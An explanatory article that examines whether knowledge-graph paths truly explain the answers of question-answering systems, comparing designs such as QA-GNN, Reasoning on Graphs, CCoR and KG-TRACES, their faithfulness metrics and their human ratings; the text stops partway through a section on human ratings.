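# Do knowledge paths make question-answering systems interpretable? How path explanations are built, rated and tested

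## What knowledge paths are and what it means for one to explain an answer

Some systems that answer questions in ordinary language also retrieve or generate a chain of facts linking the question to the answer. Their developers present the chain as something a person can inspect to see why the system gave that answer. The facts usually come from a knowledge graph, which stores entities as nodes and the relations between them as named links. Anyone can follow a chain such as "fungus grows in caves, and a cave is a geological feature", whereas the millions or billions of numerical weights a neural network uses to compute its answers mean nothing to a reader. It is harder to establish whether such a chain explains what the system did.

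### Triples, hops and paths

The fungus example comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a model that generates chains of facts. The question is "In what geological feature will you find fungus growing?" and the choices are shower stall, toenails, basement, forest and cave. To choose "cave", a person needs to know that fungus grows in moist places such as caves and that a cave is a geological feature.

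A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: a first entity, a relation and a second entity. The two facts above become (fungus, AtLocation, cave) and (cave, IsA, geological feature). A knowledge path is a chain of triples from an entity in the question to an entity in an answer, and each triple is one hop. A path with *T* hops has the form

*e*<sub>q</sub> → *r*<sub>0</sub> → *e*<sub>1</sub> → *r*<sub>1</sub> → … → *r*<sub>T−1</sub> → *e*<sub>a</sub>

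where *e*<sub>q</sub> is the question entity, *e*<sub>a</sub> the answer entity, and each *r* a relation. When *T* is 1 the path is a single triple, as with (fungus, AtLocation, cave). A two-hop path might run from fungus to "moist place" and from there to cave. Its second hop crosses a link backwards, since the natural way to store the fact is (cave, IsA, moist place). Wang and colleagues allow for this by adding a reversed copy of every relation.

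A relation path is a knowledge path with the entities removed. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "married to, then father of", a plan for finding Alice's child. In the matching knowledge path, Alice is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie. One relation path can match many knowledge paths in a graph, or none.

In the fungus case, the graph is missing the triple (cave, IsA, geological feature), so a system that only looks up stored facts may fail on a question that most children could answer. Wang and colleagues responded by training a language model to write paths, which can include triples that the graph does not contain. They call a path novel if it has at least one such triple, but the triple may be false.

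### The graphs and the question sets

Most work on everyday knowledge uses ConceptNet. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a graph of words and phrases with over 8 million nodes and over 21 million links. Its contents come from the online dictionary Wiktionary, a crowdsourcing project, games designed to collect common knowledge, and several older databases. Its 36 core relations range from specific ones, such as PartOf, UsedFor and Causes, to the vague RelatedTo. A node often combines all the senses of a word, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb can share one, and a path through that node may switch from one sense to the other.

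*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents 12,247 five-choice questions built from ConceptNet. The team took a concept such as "river" and three others that the graph links to it by the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Crowd workers wrote one question for each of the three, picked a fourth choice from concepts with the same relation to "river", and invented a fifth. People answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.9% for the best model the team tried in 2018. By 2020, a model on the official leaderboard had reached 79.1%.

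Because of this recipe, ConceptNet holds a one-hop path of the same type from the question's main concept to at least four of the five choices, three of them wrong, so the existence of a path is no evidence for an answer. For example, fungus grows in shower stalls, on toenails, in basements and in forests. The workers also never saw the relation behind their question and often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" started from an AtLocation triple. The triple behind a question is therefore an unreliable record of why its answer is right.

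OpenBookQA, also multiple choice, has a similarly loose link between its questions and the facts behind them. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes its 5,957 four-choice science questions. Workers wrote each question from one of 1,326 elementary facts, and answering it was meant to require a further piece of common knowledge. For example, one question asks which of four objects lets the most heat through, and the answer follows from the fact that metal conducts heat and the knowledge that steel is a metal. Human accuracy is close to 92%. When the team checked 100 of the questions, 21 did not necessarily need the science fact they were written from.

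Two other datasets offer no answer choices, and systems must find the answers in Freebase, a graph of about 126 million triples, many of them about named people, places and works. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of them, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), which pairs 4,737 questions with formal queries that compute the answers from Freebase's last version, dated August 2015. For "who voiced meg on family guy?" the query starts at Meg Griffin, follows one relation to the character's television appearances and another to the actors, and then applies two filters to keep only appearances in Family Guy and only voice roles. The triples that a reference query traverses to reach the correct answer form the answer path. In this example the path is only part of the reasoning, because without the filters the same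 two hops could end at the wrong actor.

Talmor and Berant automatically extended those queries to produce the 34,689 questions in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), introduced in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (2018). About 45% add a second condition to a simple question, and another 45% nest one question inside another. According to *PGDA-KGQA* (2025), WebQSP questions typically need at most two hops and CWQ questions up to four.

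Scores on both sets warrant some caution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples by hand and judged 52% of 100 WebQSP items and 49.3% of 300 CWQ items to be correct. Around 30 papers on graph-supported language models from 2023 to 2025 had used one or both sets. Some labels were wrong and others were out of date. For example, one question asks who is president of Peru "now", and its labelled answer is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016. A path that ends at Humala would match the label but mislead a reader.

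### The case for paths

Advocates of knowledge paths, such as Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Think-on-Graph*, argue that a path lets people trace an answer to its source and correct it there. They describe knowledge graphs as "structured, explicit, and editable". Suppose a system answered "basement" and displayed the triple (basement, IsA, geological feature). A reader with no knowledge of machine learning could spot the error, and an editor could delete the triple. A language model's weights contain no such entry to look up, and Sun and colleagues note that updating a model's knowledge is slow and expensive by comparison.

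Paths are also short. *Think-on-Graph* limited its searches to three hops in its experiments, so a reader has at most three facts to check in each path. *Follow the Path* (2025) describes a method that collects only the shortest paths between question and answer, on the ground that these are more likely to express direct and meaningful relationships. The same paper notes that several paths can lead to one answer. This complicates explanation, because a reader who sees four paths ending at "cave" still has to learn which of them, if any, affected the system's answer.

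Wang and colleagues also object that a language model working alone may answer correctly for the wrong reasons, and measuring its accuracy does not reveal this. A graph at least provides structured evidence about the things in the question.

These are good reasons to display evidence, but weaker reasons to think that the display explains the system, because a person can check and correct every triple in a path without learning whether the system used any of them.

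### Plausibility, groundedness and faithfulness

The statement "this path explains the answer" mixes three separate claims, about plausibility, groundedness and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Groundedness is whether the stated evidence exists in the graph and supports the answer. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what produced the model's answer.

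The usual reference for separating plausibility from faithfulness is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Drawing on earlier work, Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature conflated the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it convinces the judge while misdescribing the model, which may be the worst outcome. They argue that human ratings cannot catch this, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Calling a design "inherently interpretable" does not help either, because that is only a claim until someone tests it. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and want faithfulness to be judged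 by degree.

Groundedness should be considered separately from these two. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's warning that being faithful is not the same as giving a correct argument for the task. For example, a correct argument for "cave" exists whether or not any model has seen the question.

The cave example shows how the three can differ. If a system answers "cave" and displays only (fungus, AtLocation, cave), most people would accept the path because the triple is true and reads well. The path is plausible but poorly grounded, because it omits the fact that distinguishes the cave, and a matching triple would support "toenails" equally well. If a language model writes the missing triple, the argument is complete and correct, but it is still poorly grounded because half of it has no source in the graph, where a reader would go to check it.

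Next, suppose an editor adds (cave, IsA, geological feature) to the graph and the system displays both facts. The explanation is now plausible and grounded, but it may not be faithful. The model may have picked "cave" because "cave" and "geological" often occur together in its training text, and it might have given the same answer with no graph at all. Such an answer would come from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights without supplied evidence. Sun and colleagues describe a milder case. Their graph has no triple for the majority party of the country whose capital is Canberra, so the system finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) and the language model supplies Albanese's party from parametric knowledge. The path is relevant and true but stops one step short of the answer.

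Faithfulness can also hold when the other two fail. Suppose a model favours whichever choice has the most RelatedTo links to "fungus". Showing those links would describe the computation accurately but give a reader no reason to believe the answer. Or suppose the model wrongly answers "toenails" because of a triple that places fungus there. Although that path is a bad argument for the answer, it explains the mistake well, which is what an engineer repairing the system would want. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness must work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and should not compare explanations with human-written labels.

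Plausibility and faithfulness may still be related in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scores free-text explanations separately on each, with the language model GPT-4o judging plausibility, and finds a positive correlation across models. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even a reliable correlation across models would not show that a particular convincing path is faithful.

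### Two meanings of "faithful"

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two uses of "faithful", a common word in this literature. In research on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In research on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the prediction.

Work on knowledge graphs often uses "faithfulness" as text-generation research does, in a sense that amounts to groundedness. Luo and colleagues, whose subtitle includes "faithful and interpretable", measure the faithfulness of their relation paths by answer coverage, which is how many of the correct answers the retrieved paths reach. Computing this number doesn't require looking at how the language model arrived at its answer. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) still treats faithfulness as whether the retrieved context entails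 the generated answer.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) falls somewhere between. It notes that a correct answer can come from either reasoning over the graph or recall, and its "faithfulness metrics" include a score that is higher the more directly an answer comes from the graph. The least grounded category is answers that the language model produces from parametric knowledge alone. The score gives some information about process because it records which part of the system produced the answer. In the intermediate category, the language model reasons over partial results from the graph, and the score does not measure how much those results affected the answer.

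### Why accuracy and good examples are not enough

Papers that propose path-based systems tend to support their claims of interpretability with higher accuracy and a few selected examples. With one text encoder, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.7% to 72.7% by combining generated paths with retrieved ones. Higher accuracy does not establish faithfulness, because a model can gain from an added component without using its facts as a person would. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) found that some graph-based models kept most of their accuracy after the graph was extensively corrupted.

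An attractive example shows only that a sensible path and a correct answer appeared together, which can happen even when the model never relied on the path. One of Luo and colleagues' showcase questions asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. Their system retrieves a path through the St. Louis Cardinals to Busch Stadium, gives that answer and cites the path. It also retrieves a second path, with the same relations, that ends at Roger Dean Stadium. Neither path gives a reason to choose one stadium over the other, so the choice must have come from something else, perhaps the order of the paths in the prompt, training on similar questions, or the model's parametric knowledge.

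## How a path enters the computation of an answer

A system relies on a path if the path makes a difference to the answer. We can often tell from a system's equations, before running an experiment, whether it could have reached the answer without the path. To do this, we check the design for a bypass, meaning a route from the question to the answer that avoids the path, and most designs have one.

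### Paths as vectors

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so a system can convert each path into a vector and let the network combine them. Wang and colleagues built their model this way. For each answer choice, a language model reads the question together with that choice and produces a text vector **c**. The system then takes the paths that link entities in the question to entities in the choice, turns each into a path vector **p**, and blends them into a single knowledge vector:

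**k** = Σ<sub>p</sub> α<sub>p</sub> **p**

The attention weights α<sub>p</sub> are positive and add up to 1, so **k** is a weighted average of the paths. The weights come from comparing each path vector with the text vector:

α<sub>p</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>p</sub>) / Σ<sub>p′</sub> exp(*s*<sub>p′</sub>), where *s*<sub>p</sub> = **c**ᵀ tanh(**W** **p** + **b**)

Here **W** and **b** hold numbers learned in training, and tanh squeezes each entry to between −1 and 1. The better a path matches the text, by this measure, the larger its share of the average. The system then joins **c** and **k** end to end, and a linear scorer multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds up the results:

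*f*(*q*, *a*) = **w** · [**c**; **k**] + *b*′

The choice with the highest score becomes the answer. It is tempting to show a reader the path with the largest weight and call it the reason. But because the scorer is linear, the score splits into separate parts. If **w**<sub>c</sub> and **w**<sub>k</sub> are the portions of **w** that multiply **c** and **k**, then

*f*(*q*, *a*) = **w**<sub>c</sub> · **c** + Σ<sub>p</sub> α<sub>p</sub> (**w**<sub>k</sub> · **p**) + *b*′

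A path therefore adds α<sub>p</sub> (**w**<sub>k</sub> · **p**) to the score. If **w**<sub>k</sub> · **p** is close to zero, the path adds almost nothing, even with a weight α<sub>p</sub> of 0.9. The text term, **w**<sub>c</sub> · **c**, is the bypass because it contains no path. Suppose it gives "cave" 3.0 points and "basement" 1.0, and the paths add 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. "Cave" wins by 3.2 to 1.3, and would still win by 3.0 to 1.0 without the paths. The text term can answer many questions by itself, since the language model without any graph came within about four percentage points of the full system's accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

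The weights for each choice must add up to 1, so they also don't indicate whether any of its paths is good. If the graph holds only one path to "toenails", that path gets a weight of 1, however irrelevant it is.

The path vector can also leave out part of what a reader sees. For paths retrieved from the graph, Wang and colleagues compute it from the first entity, the last entity and the entry-by-entry product of the relation vectors, so it omits the entities in between. In the path from fungus to "moist place" to cave, "moist place" explains the connection to a reader, but the model never receives it. The vector also loses the order of the relations, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. For paths written by their generator, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, the vector is an average of GPT-2's internal states over the whole path. This average includes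 information from the middle entity, along with whatever else GPT-2 associates with the words in the path.

Researchers had already argued over attention weights in text classifiers, where each weight belongs to a word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often failed to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and concluded that they are only a noisy predictor of importance. In their tests, setting the largest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged (recounted in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, 2022), although words with the largest weights generally mattered more than words with the smallest.

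Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the critics had not proved that attention is useless as an explanation. Whichever side is right, a large weight is a reasonable hint about which path to test. It is weaker evidence in a path model because the scorer also receives the text vector.

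### The graph-network version

Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, replaced the list of paths with a graph neural network, in which every node repeatedly updates its vector using messages from its neighbours. Their system extracts the part of ConceptNet that connects the question's entities with those of an answer choice, and keeps the 200 nodes that a language model scores as most relevant. It then adds one extra node to represent the question and choice, links it to the entities they mention, and runs five rounds of messages. Attention weights set the strength of each message. The probability of a choice is

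*p*(*a* | *q*) ∝ exp(MLP(**z**<sup>LM</sup>, **z**<sup>GNN</sup>, **g**))

where MLP is a small neural network, **z**<sup>LM</sup> is the language model's vector for the question and choice, **z**<sup>GNN</sup> is the extra node's vector after the last round, and **g** summarises the other nodes. The term **z**<sup>LM</sup> is a bypass of the same sort as **c**. A less obvious one runs through the graph itself. The extra node starts out with the language model's vector, and each round adds to the node's old vector instead of replacing it. **z**<sup>GNN</sup> would therefore still carry the text even if the messages contributed nothing.

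Yasunaga and colleagues interpret an answer by starting at the extra node and following the links with high attention weights. In one example, these links lead from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and then to "office building", the model's answer. In another, the question is what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair". When they removed the negation, the weight on "hair" rose and the model's answer changed from "art supply" to "hair brush", as it should. The language model RoBERTa alone answered "hair brush" with and without the negation.

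Adding the graph network raised accuracy on questions with negation from 54.2% to 58.8%, which is fair evidence that the graph component as a whole is useful. The evidence for any particular path is weak, because deleting "not" changes the text vector as well as the attention weights, and either change could have altered the answer.

### Paths as text in a prompt

Systems built on large language models can write the path into the prompt instead of using path vectors. Luo and colleagues' system, Reasoning on Graphs, does this in three steps. One of their example questions is what type of government is used in the country with Northern District.

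1. *Planning.* A fine-tuned language model, LLaMA2-Chat-7B, receives the question and proposes relation paths that might help. The system keeps the three most probable. A suitable plan here is to go from a district to the country it belongs to, and from the country to its form of government.
2. *Retrieval.* A search program starts at Northern District in Freebase, follows each relation path and collects every matching knowledge path. One match goes from Northern District to Israel to "parliamentary system".
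3. *Reasoning.* The language model receives the question and all the retrieved paths as text, and writes the answer.

The retrieval step guarantees that the paths in the prompt exist in the graph. No such guarantee covers the last step. Luo and colleagues summarise the whole procedure as

*P*(*a* | *q*, *G*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) *P*(*z* | *q*)

where *G* is the graph and *z* runs over relation paths. The factor *P*(*z* | *q*) belongs to planning, and the other factor is the probability of answer *a* given the question, the path and the graph. The notation suggests that the answer depends on the path, but the equation is just as true of a model that ignores paths. For such a model *P*(*a* | *q*, *z*, *G*) equals *P*(*a* | *q*) whatever *z* is. The planning probabilities add up to 1, so the sum reduces to *P*(*a* | *q*), the model's answer from parametric knowledge.

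Training does not ensure that the model uses the paths either. It teaches the reasoning step to give the correct answer a higher probability when the paths are in the prompt, and it rewards an answer recalled from the weights as much as one read from a path.

The system also writes an explanation, but in Luo and colleagues' examples it comes after the answer. The model states that the country has a parliamentary system and then lists the two triples. A language model generates text in order, so that list cannot have influenced the answer. The paths in the prompt could have influenced it, but whether they did is an open question.

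Luo and colleagues ran variants of their system that are relevant here. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the system finds).

| Variant | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No paths in the prompt | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Randomly chosen paths in the prompt | 35.2 | 37.6 |
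| Every end entity counts as an answer, with no reasoning step | 49.6 | 22.3 |

Good paths raised the score by more than 20 points on both datasets, so the prompt matters on average. On WebQSP, random paths led to a lower score than no paths, which also suggests that the prompt's contents affect the model's answers. On CWQ, random paths did slightly better than none, although the paper describes them as worse in general. These averages don't show whether a particular answer depended on a path, since the model scored 49.7 on WebQSP without any paths.

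The last row of the table gives the results without the reasoning step, when every end entity is taken as an answer. Compared with the full system, recall on WebQSP rises from 75.8% to 79.9%, but precision falls from 74.8% to 46.9%, and on CWQ precision falls from 57.7% to 18.9%. In the full system, then, the language model discards many wrong end entities. The paths do not record its reasons for discarding them, just as they did not record the reason for the choice between the two stadiums.

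*PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) still follows this pattern. It criticizes earlier systems for putting all retrieved paths in the prompt without ranking them, and instead selects "important" ones. Asked for Amazon's competitor, it should prefer the path on which Amazon and Walmart both invest in retail to the path on which both are partners of Google. A separate scoring network, trained on which entities are correct answers, selects the paths before the language model receives any input. A path therefore counts as "important" if it is likely to lead to a correct answer, whether or not the language model then uses it.

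### Running the path as a query

A system can keep the answer from bypassing the path by running the path as a program on the graph and returning the entities it reaches as the answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, from August 2026, describes CCoR, a system that does this whenever it can.

The paper's main example asks which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar. A language model first builds a main chain of relations, from the award to its winners and from the winners to the directors they worked with. At each hop the system looks up which relations are available in the graph, and the language model scores them and keeps the best three. It then decides whether to extend the chain, go back to an alternative, stop, or deal with a remaining condition. Here the condition "American"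 remains, so the model builds a constraint chain that runs from the directors to their nationality. The system writes both chains as a query in SPARQL, a standard language for querying graphs. If *E*<sub>cand</sub> is the set of entities at the end of the main chain and *E*<sub>con</sub> the set that meets the condition, the answer is their overlap:

*E*<sub>final</sub> = *E*<sub>cand</sub> ∩ *E*<sub>con</sub>

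Once the query is written, the language model has no further effect on the answer. If an editor deleted the triple that gives Steven Spielberg's nationality, Spielberg would drop out of the answer, regardless of what the model's weights contain about him. In that sense, we can be certain without an experiment that the answer relies on the path.

The paper contrasts this with systems such as Think-on-Graph, which choose entities at every hop. In its example, such a system keeps only three of 97 Best Actor winners and so loses every director who worked only with the other 94. It then relies on the language model for the directors' nationalities, and the model may wrongly identify the British director Tom Hooper as American.

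In another example, the question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. CCoR's main chain finds eight teams, and the constraint chain keeps the one with that song, Washington Huskies football. Unlike the two stadium paths, these chains are enough to show why CCoR chose that team over the other seven.

### When execution fails

Execution gives this guarantee only when it succeeds, and CCoR has two fallbacks for when it fails. If only the constraint chain fails, the language model filters the candidates using its parametric knowledge. If both chains fail, the language model answers directly. The system logs which of these happened and assigns each answer one of three states.

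| State | Source of the final answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | The query alone | 1 |
| Synthesis | Candidates from the graph, filtered by the language model | 0.5 |
| Parametric | The language model alone | 0 |

The Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over all questions, and Faithful-F1 is KGR multiplied by F1. With the language model GPT-4.1-mini, CCoR reached a KGR of 90.4% on WebQSP and 69.1% on CWQ. Think-on-Graph reached 56.5% and 30.3% in the CCoR paper's test with the same model. Prompting GPT-4.1-mini without a graph gave an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP and, by definition, a KGR of zero.

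The log is easy to read for a single answer, but the averages are harder to interpret. With a KGR of 69.1%, the query alone could have produced anywhere from 38.2% to 69.1% of the answers. The share is 38.2% if all the remaining answers were in the synthesis state, and 69.1% if they were all parametric. On WebQSP, the same arithmetic gives a range of 80.8% to 90.4%.

Another limitation of Faithful-F1 is that it multiplies two averages, so its value would be the same whether the executed answers were correct or wrong.

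KGR can also rise much more than accuracy. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, switching from GPT-4.1-mini to the stronger GPT-5.4-mini raised KGR from 61.9% to 77.3%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose only from 68.4% to 70.2%. Many answers from the fallbacks may already have been correct, in which case the stronger model may have mainly changed where correct answers came from.

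### Why the system chose that path

A fully executed path shows which relations the system followed, such as "award winner" and then "worked with", but it doesn't explain why the system preferred them to the alternatives. CCoR's language model scores each relation for how well it suits the question, how well it fits the chain so far and how close it seems to bring the search to an answer. These scores come from the model's weights, whose opacity is the problem paths were supposed to address.

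A correct answer does not show that the system chose the right path. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, give the example of a question about the nationality of someone's sibling. The relation path "sibling, then nationality" reaches the correct answer, but so does "nationality" alone, because the two people come from the same country. If a system executed the shorter path and displayed it, the explanation would be faithful to the computation, but the reasoning would be wrong, and the system would fail on siblings of different nationalities.

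Such coincidences are common enough to matter. Gao and colleagues took training questions with more than one path to a correct answer and ranked each question's paths by how closely their end entities matched the full set of correct answers. The top-ranked path was the path in the reference query for 71.3% of the sampled WebQSP questions but only 22.2% of the sampled CWQ questions.

Training can build the same confusion into a system. Reasoning on Graphs learns to plan from the shortest paths between question and answer, so any shortest path counts as a good example, even if it doesn't fit the question. Gao and colleagues found that its top-ranked path matched the reference query for 62.3% of WebQSP questions and 45.1% of CWQ questions. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since two different paths can both be sound, but it does mean that reaching the answer is poor evidence that the system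 followed the question. Gao and colleagues train a small model to score paths against the wording of the question. It picks better paths, but its scores are as hard to explain as the ones they replace.

### Steps that carry a source label

A developer can train a model to label the source of each reasoning step instead of restricting how it answers. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write out its reasoning and tag each step as "KG", for facts from the graph, or "INFERRED", for the model's own knowledge. A second pair of tags marks each step as effective or ineffective in reaching the answer.

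Qwen-72B-Instruct was given each training question, the correct answer and some possibly useful paths, and wrote a tagged chain of reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B then learned to produce similar text. People checked 150 of the training examples and judged 86% of those from WebQSP and 83% of those from CWQ to be logically sound and factually correct. But the examples show how Qwen-72B-Instruct justified an answer it had been given. The training did not compare the tags with the computation Qwen2.5-7B performs when it answers.

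Wu and colleagues later tested whether the tags match the evidence. They sampled 300 test questions for which the model had used both source tags, removed the tags, and asked another language model, GPT6-Sol, whether the supplied paths supported each claim.

| Tag | Claims supported by the supplied paths | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| KG | 1,414 of 1,745 | 81.0% |
| INFERRED | 212 of 814 | 26.0% |

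The tags clearly carry information, but a reader who trusted every "KG" tag would be wrong about nearly one claim in five, which is a lot for a label meant to mark claims that need no further checking. The test also measures only groundedness. The judge counts a claim as supported if it agrees with a path in the prompt, even if the model would have written the same sentence from parametric knowledge. The model may also get a tag right by copying it when it restates a path, because the prompt can already mark each path as "KG" or "INFERRED".

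Other results from the same paper suggest that many answers did not need the paths. The model's first answer was correct for 87.1% of WebQSP questions with retrieved paths and 76.6% with no paths, so it must have been correct under both conditions for at least 63.7% of the questions. For those questions, a "KG" tag may correctly identify where a fact can be found even though the model did not need the path to answer correctly. The tags were not needed for accuracy either, since a version without the tags scored slightly higher with retrieved paths, at 88.1%.

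Labels are still useful because an "INFERRED" tag warns readers that a step needs checking outside the graph. Of the other designs in this section, only CCoR's log offers such a warning. For 32.7% of CWQ questions and 11.5% of WebQSP questions, none of the model's three best relation paths could be followed in the graph. A prompt-based system that hides such failures leaves readers to assume that the graph supplied the answer.

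### What each design guarantees

| Design | Examples | Guaranteed by the design | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths become vectors | Wang and colleagues' model, QA-GNN | The scorer receives information from the graph | Whether that information changed the answer, and which path it came from |
| Paths become text in a prompt | Reasoning on Graphs, PathMind | The retrieved paths exist in the graph and were in the prompt | Whether the model used them, and how it chose among their end entities |
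| The path runs as a query | CCoR, structured state | The answer is exactly what the query returns | Why the model chose this path, and whether it fits the question |
| The path supplies candidates only | CCoR, synthesis state | Every answer comes from a list found in the graph | Why the model kept some candidates and dropped others |
| The model labels its own steps | KG-TRACES | Nothing about reliance | Whether each label is correct, and whether the step affected the answer |

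## Rating a sample of generated paths for validity, novelty and relevance

A language model that generates paths can supply facts missing from its source graph, but it can also make facts up. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the output of their 2020 path generator with automatic measures and human raters, and concluded that its paths are "typically interpretable, novel, and relevant to the task". The ratings support "relevant" fairly well, but "novel" is a weaker claim than it sounds, and the evidence for "interpretable" comes from selected examples.

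### How the generator learns to write paths

The training data came from random walks on ConceptNet. A program started at an entity, moved to a random neighbour, picked one of the relations that linked the two, and repeated this for up to three hops. Wang and colleagues first removed seven relations they considered uninformative, including RelatedTo, Synonym and Antonym, and did not let a walk use the same relation twice. Walks from all over the graph produced 2,825,692 paths, 90% of which were used for training.

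They then fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on these paths. Each training example is a line of text that opens with the path's last entity and a separator, followed by the path itself from its first entity onwards. To connect "magazine" with "bookstore", for example, the model receives "bookstore", the separator and "magazine", and has to write the rest. Training minimises

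*L* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t−1</sub>)

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the *t*-th word or piece of a word, and the sum covers only the part that the model has to write. The lower *L* is, the more probable the model finds the real paths.

To answer a question, the system pairs every entity in the question with every entity in the answer choices. GPT-2 generates one path for each pair, always taking the most probable next piece of text. In CommonsenseQA, each choice counts as one entity, so a question with two recognised entities and five choices yields ten paths. GPT-2's weights stay fixed while the rest of the system is trained.

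Every training example is a connection that exists in the graph, and none has "no connection" as the right output. The model will therefore generate a path linking fungus to toenails as readily as one linking fungus to a cave.

### Accuracy with and without the paths

The table shows test accuracy with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder. The "from-scratch" generator has the same architecture as GPT-2 but starts from random weights, so its only training data is the random walks.

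| System | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder alone | 68.69% | 64.80% |
| With retrieved paths | 69.59% | 65.20% |
| With the from-scratch generator | 68.75% | 65.50% |
| With the pretrained generator | 71.55% | 68.40% |
| With the pretrained generator and retrieved paths | 72.68% | 71.20% |

The best system scored 4.0 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 6.4 points higher on OpenBookQA than the text encoder alone. Gains were larger when there were fewer labelled questions. With a fifth of the CommonsenseQA training set, accuracy rose from 55.28% to 63.72%. On OpenBookQA, the gain was smaller when the encoder also received relevant science facts, which gave 78.40% without generated paths and 80.05% with them.

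The generator trained from scratch added almost nothing, so the benefit depends on what GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text before it was trained on ConceptNet. The table can't show whether that knowledge helps through the facts in the paths or in some other way.

### What the automatic measures count

Wang and colleagues applied seven measures to paths for the test questions. In the table, "pretrained" and "scratch" refer to the two generators.

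| Measure | Definition | CommonsenseQA: pretrained / scratch | OpenBookQA: pretrained / scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Share of paths that link the two given entities | 97.33 / 91.16 | 96.03 / 96.01 |
| Valid entity | Share of entities found in ConceptNet | 98.64 / 97.78 | 99.21 / 97.97 |
| Valid relation | Share of relations found in ConceptNet | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Triple score | Average score of the triples missing from ConceptNet | 59.31 / 53.27 | 57.74 / 50.62 |
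| Novelty | Share of paths with at least one missing triple | 75.82 / 58.18 | 78.93 / 53.81 |
| Human validity | Average rating of how valid the path is | 89.20 / 60.13 | 84.93 / 53.73 |
| Human relevance | Average rating of how relevant the path is to the question | 87.53 / 70.53 | 88.13 / 74.00 |

Connection, valid entity and valid relation are checks of form. The absurd path (fungus, IsA, cave) would pass all three.

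The triple score is the only automatic measure that concerns truth. It comes from a separate model that Li and colleagues built in 2016 to predict missing ConceptNet facts. The model represents the two entities by vectors **h** and **t**, built from their word vectors, and each relation by a learned matrix **M**<sub>r</sub>. It computes **h**ᵀ**M**<sub>r</sub>**t** and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as true. The pretrained generator's average is 0.593, not far above that threshold.

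Wang and colleagues trusted the scorer partly because of its reported accuracy of 92.5%. However, Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, had found that most triples in the test behind such figures were minor rewordings of training triples. Another of Li and colleagues' scorers, a small neural network, reached an F1 of 0.950 on the third of test triples closest to the training data but only 0.720 on the most distant third. Jastrzębski and colleagues also used four scorers to rank candidate facts from Wikipedia and had people rate each scorer's top 100. Most of the candidates were far from the training data, and the bilinear scorer from Li and colleagues' work came last. Wang and colleagues apply a scorer of this kind only to triples missing from ConceptNet, where it is least reliable.

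The score skips stored triples, so it also misses errors in how triples fit together. Two true triples can share a node such as "lead" but use different senses of the word. If both are in ConceptNet, the path passes every formal check and gets no triple score, so only a human rater could catch the mistake.

### What a human score of 89.20 means

For each generator and question set, Wang and colleagues drew 50 paths at random. Three people, who could see the question and its answer choices, rated the validity and relevance of every path from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Very"). Each published average is therefore based on 150 ratings.

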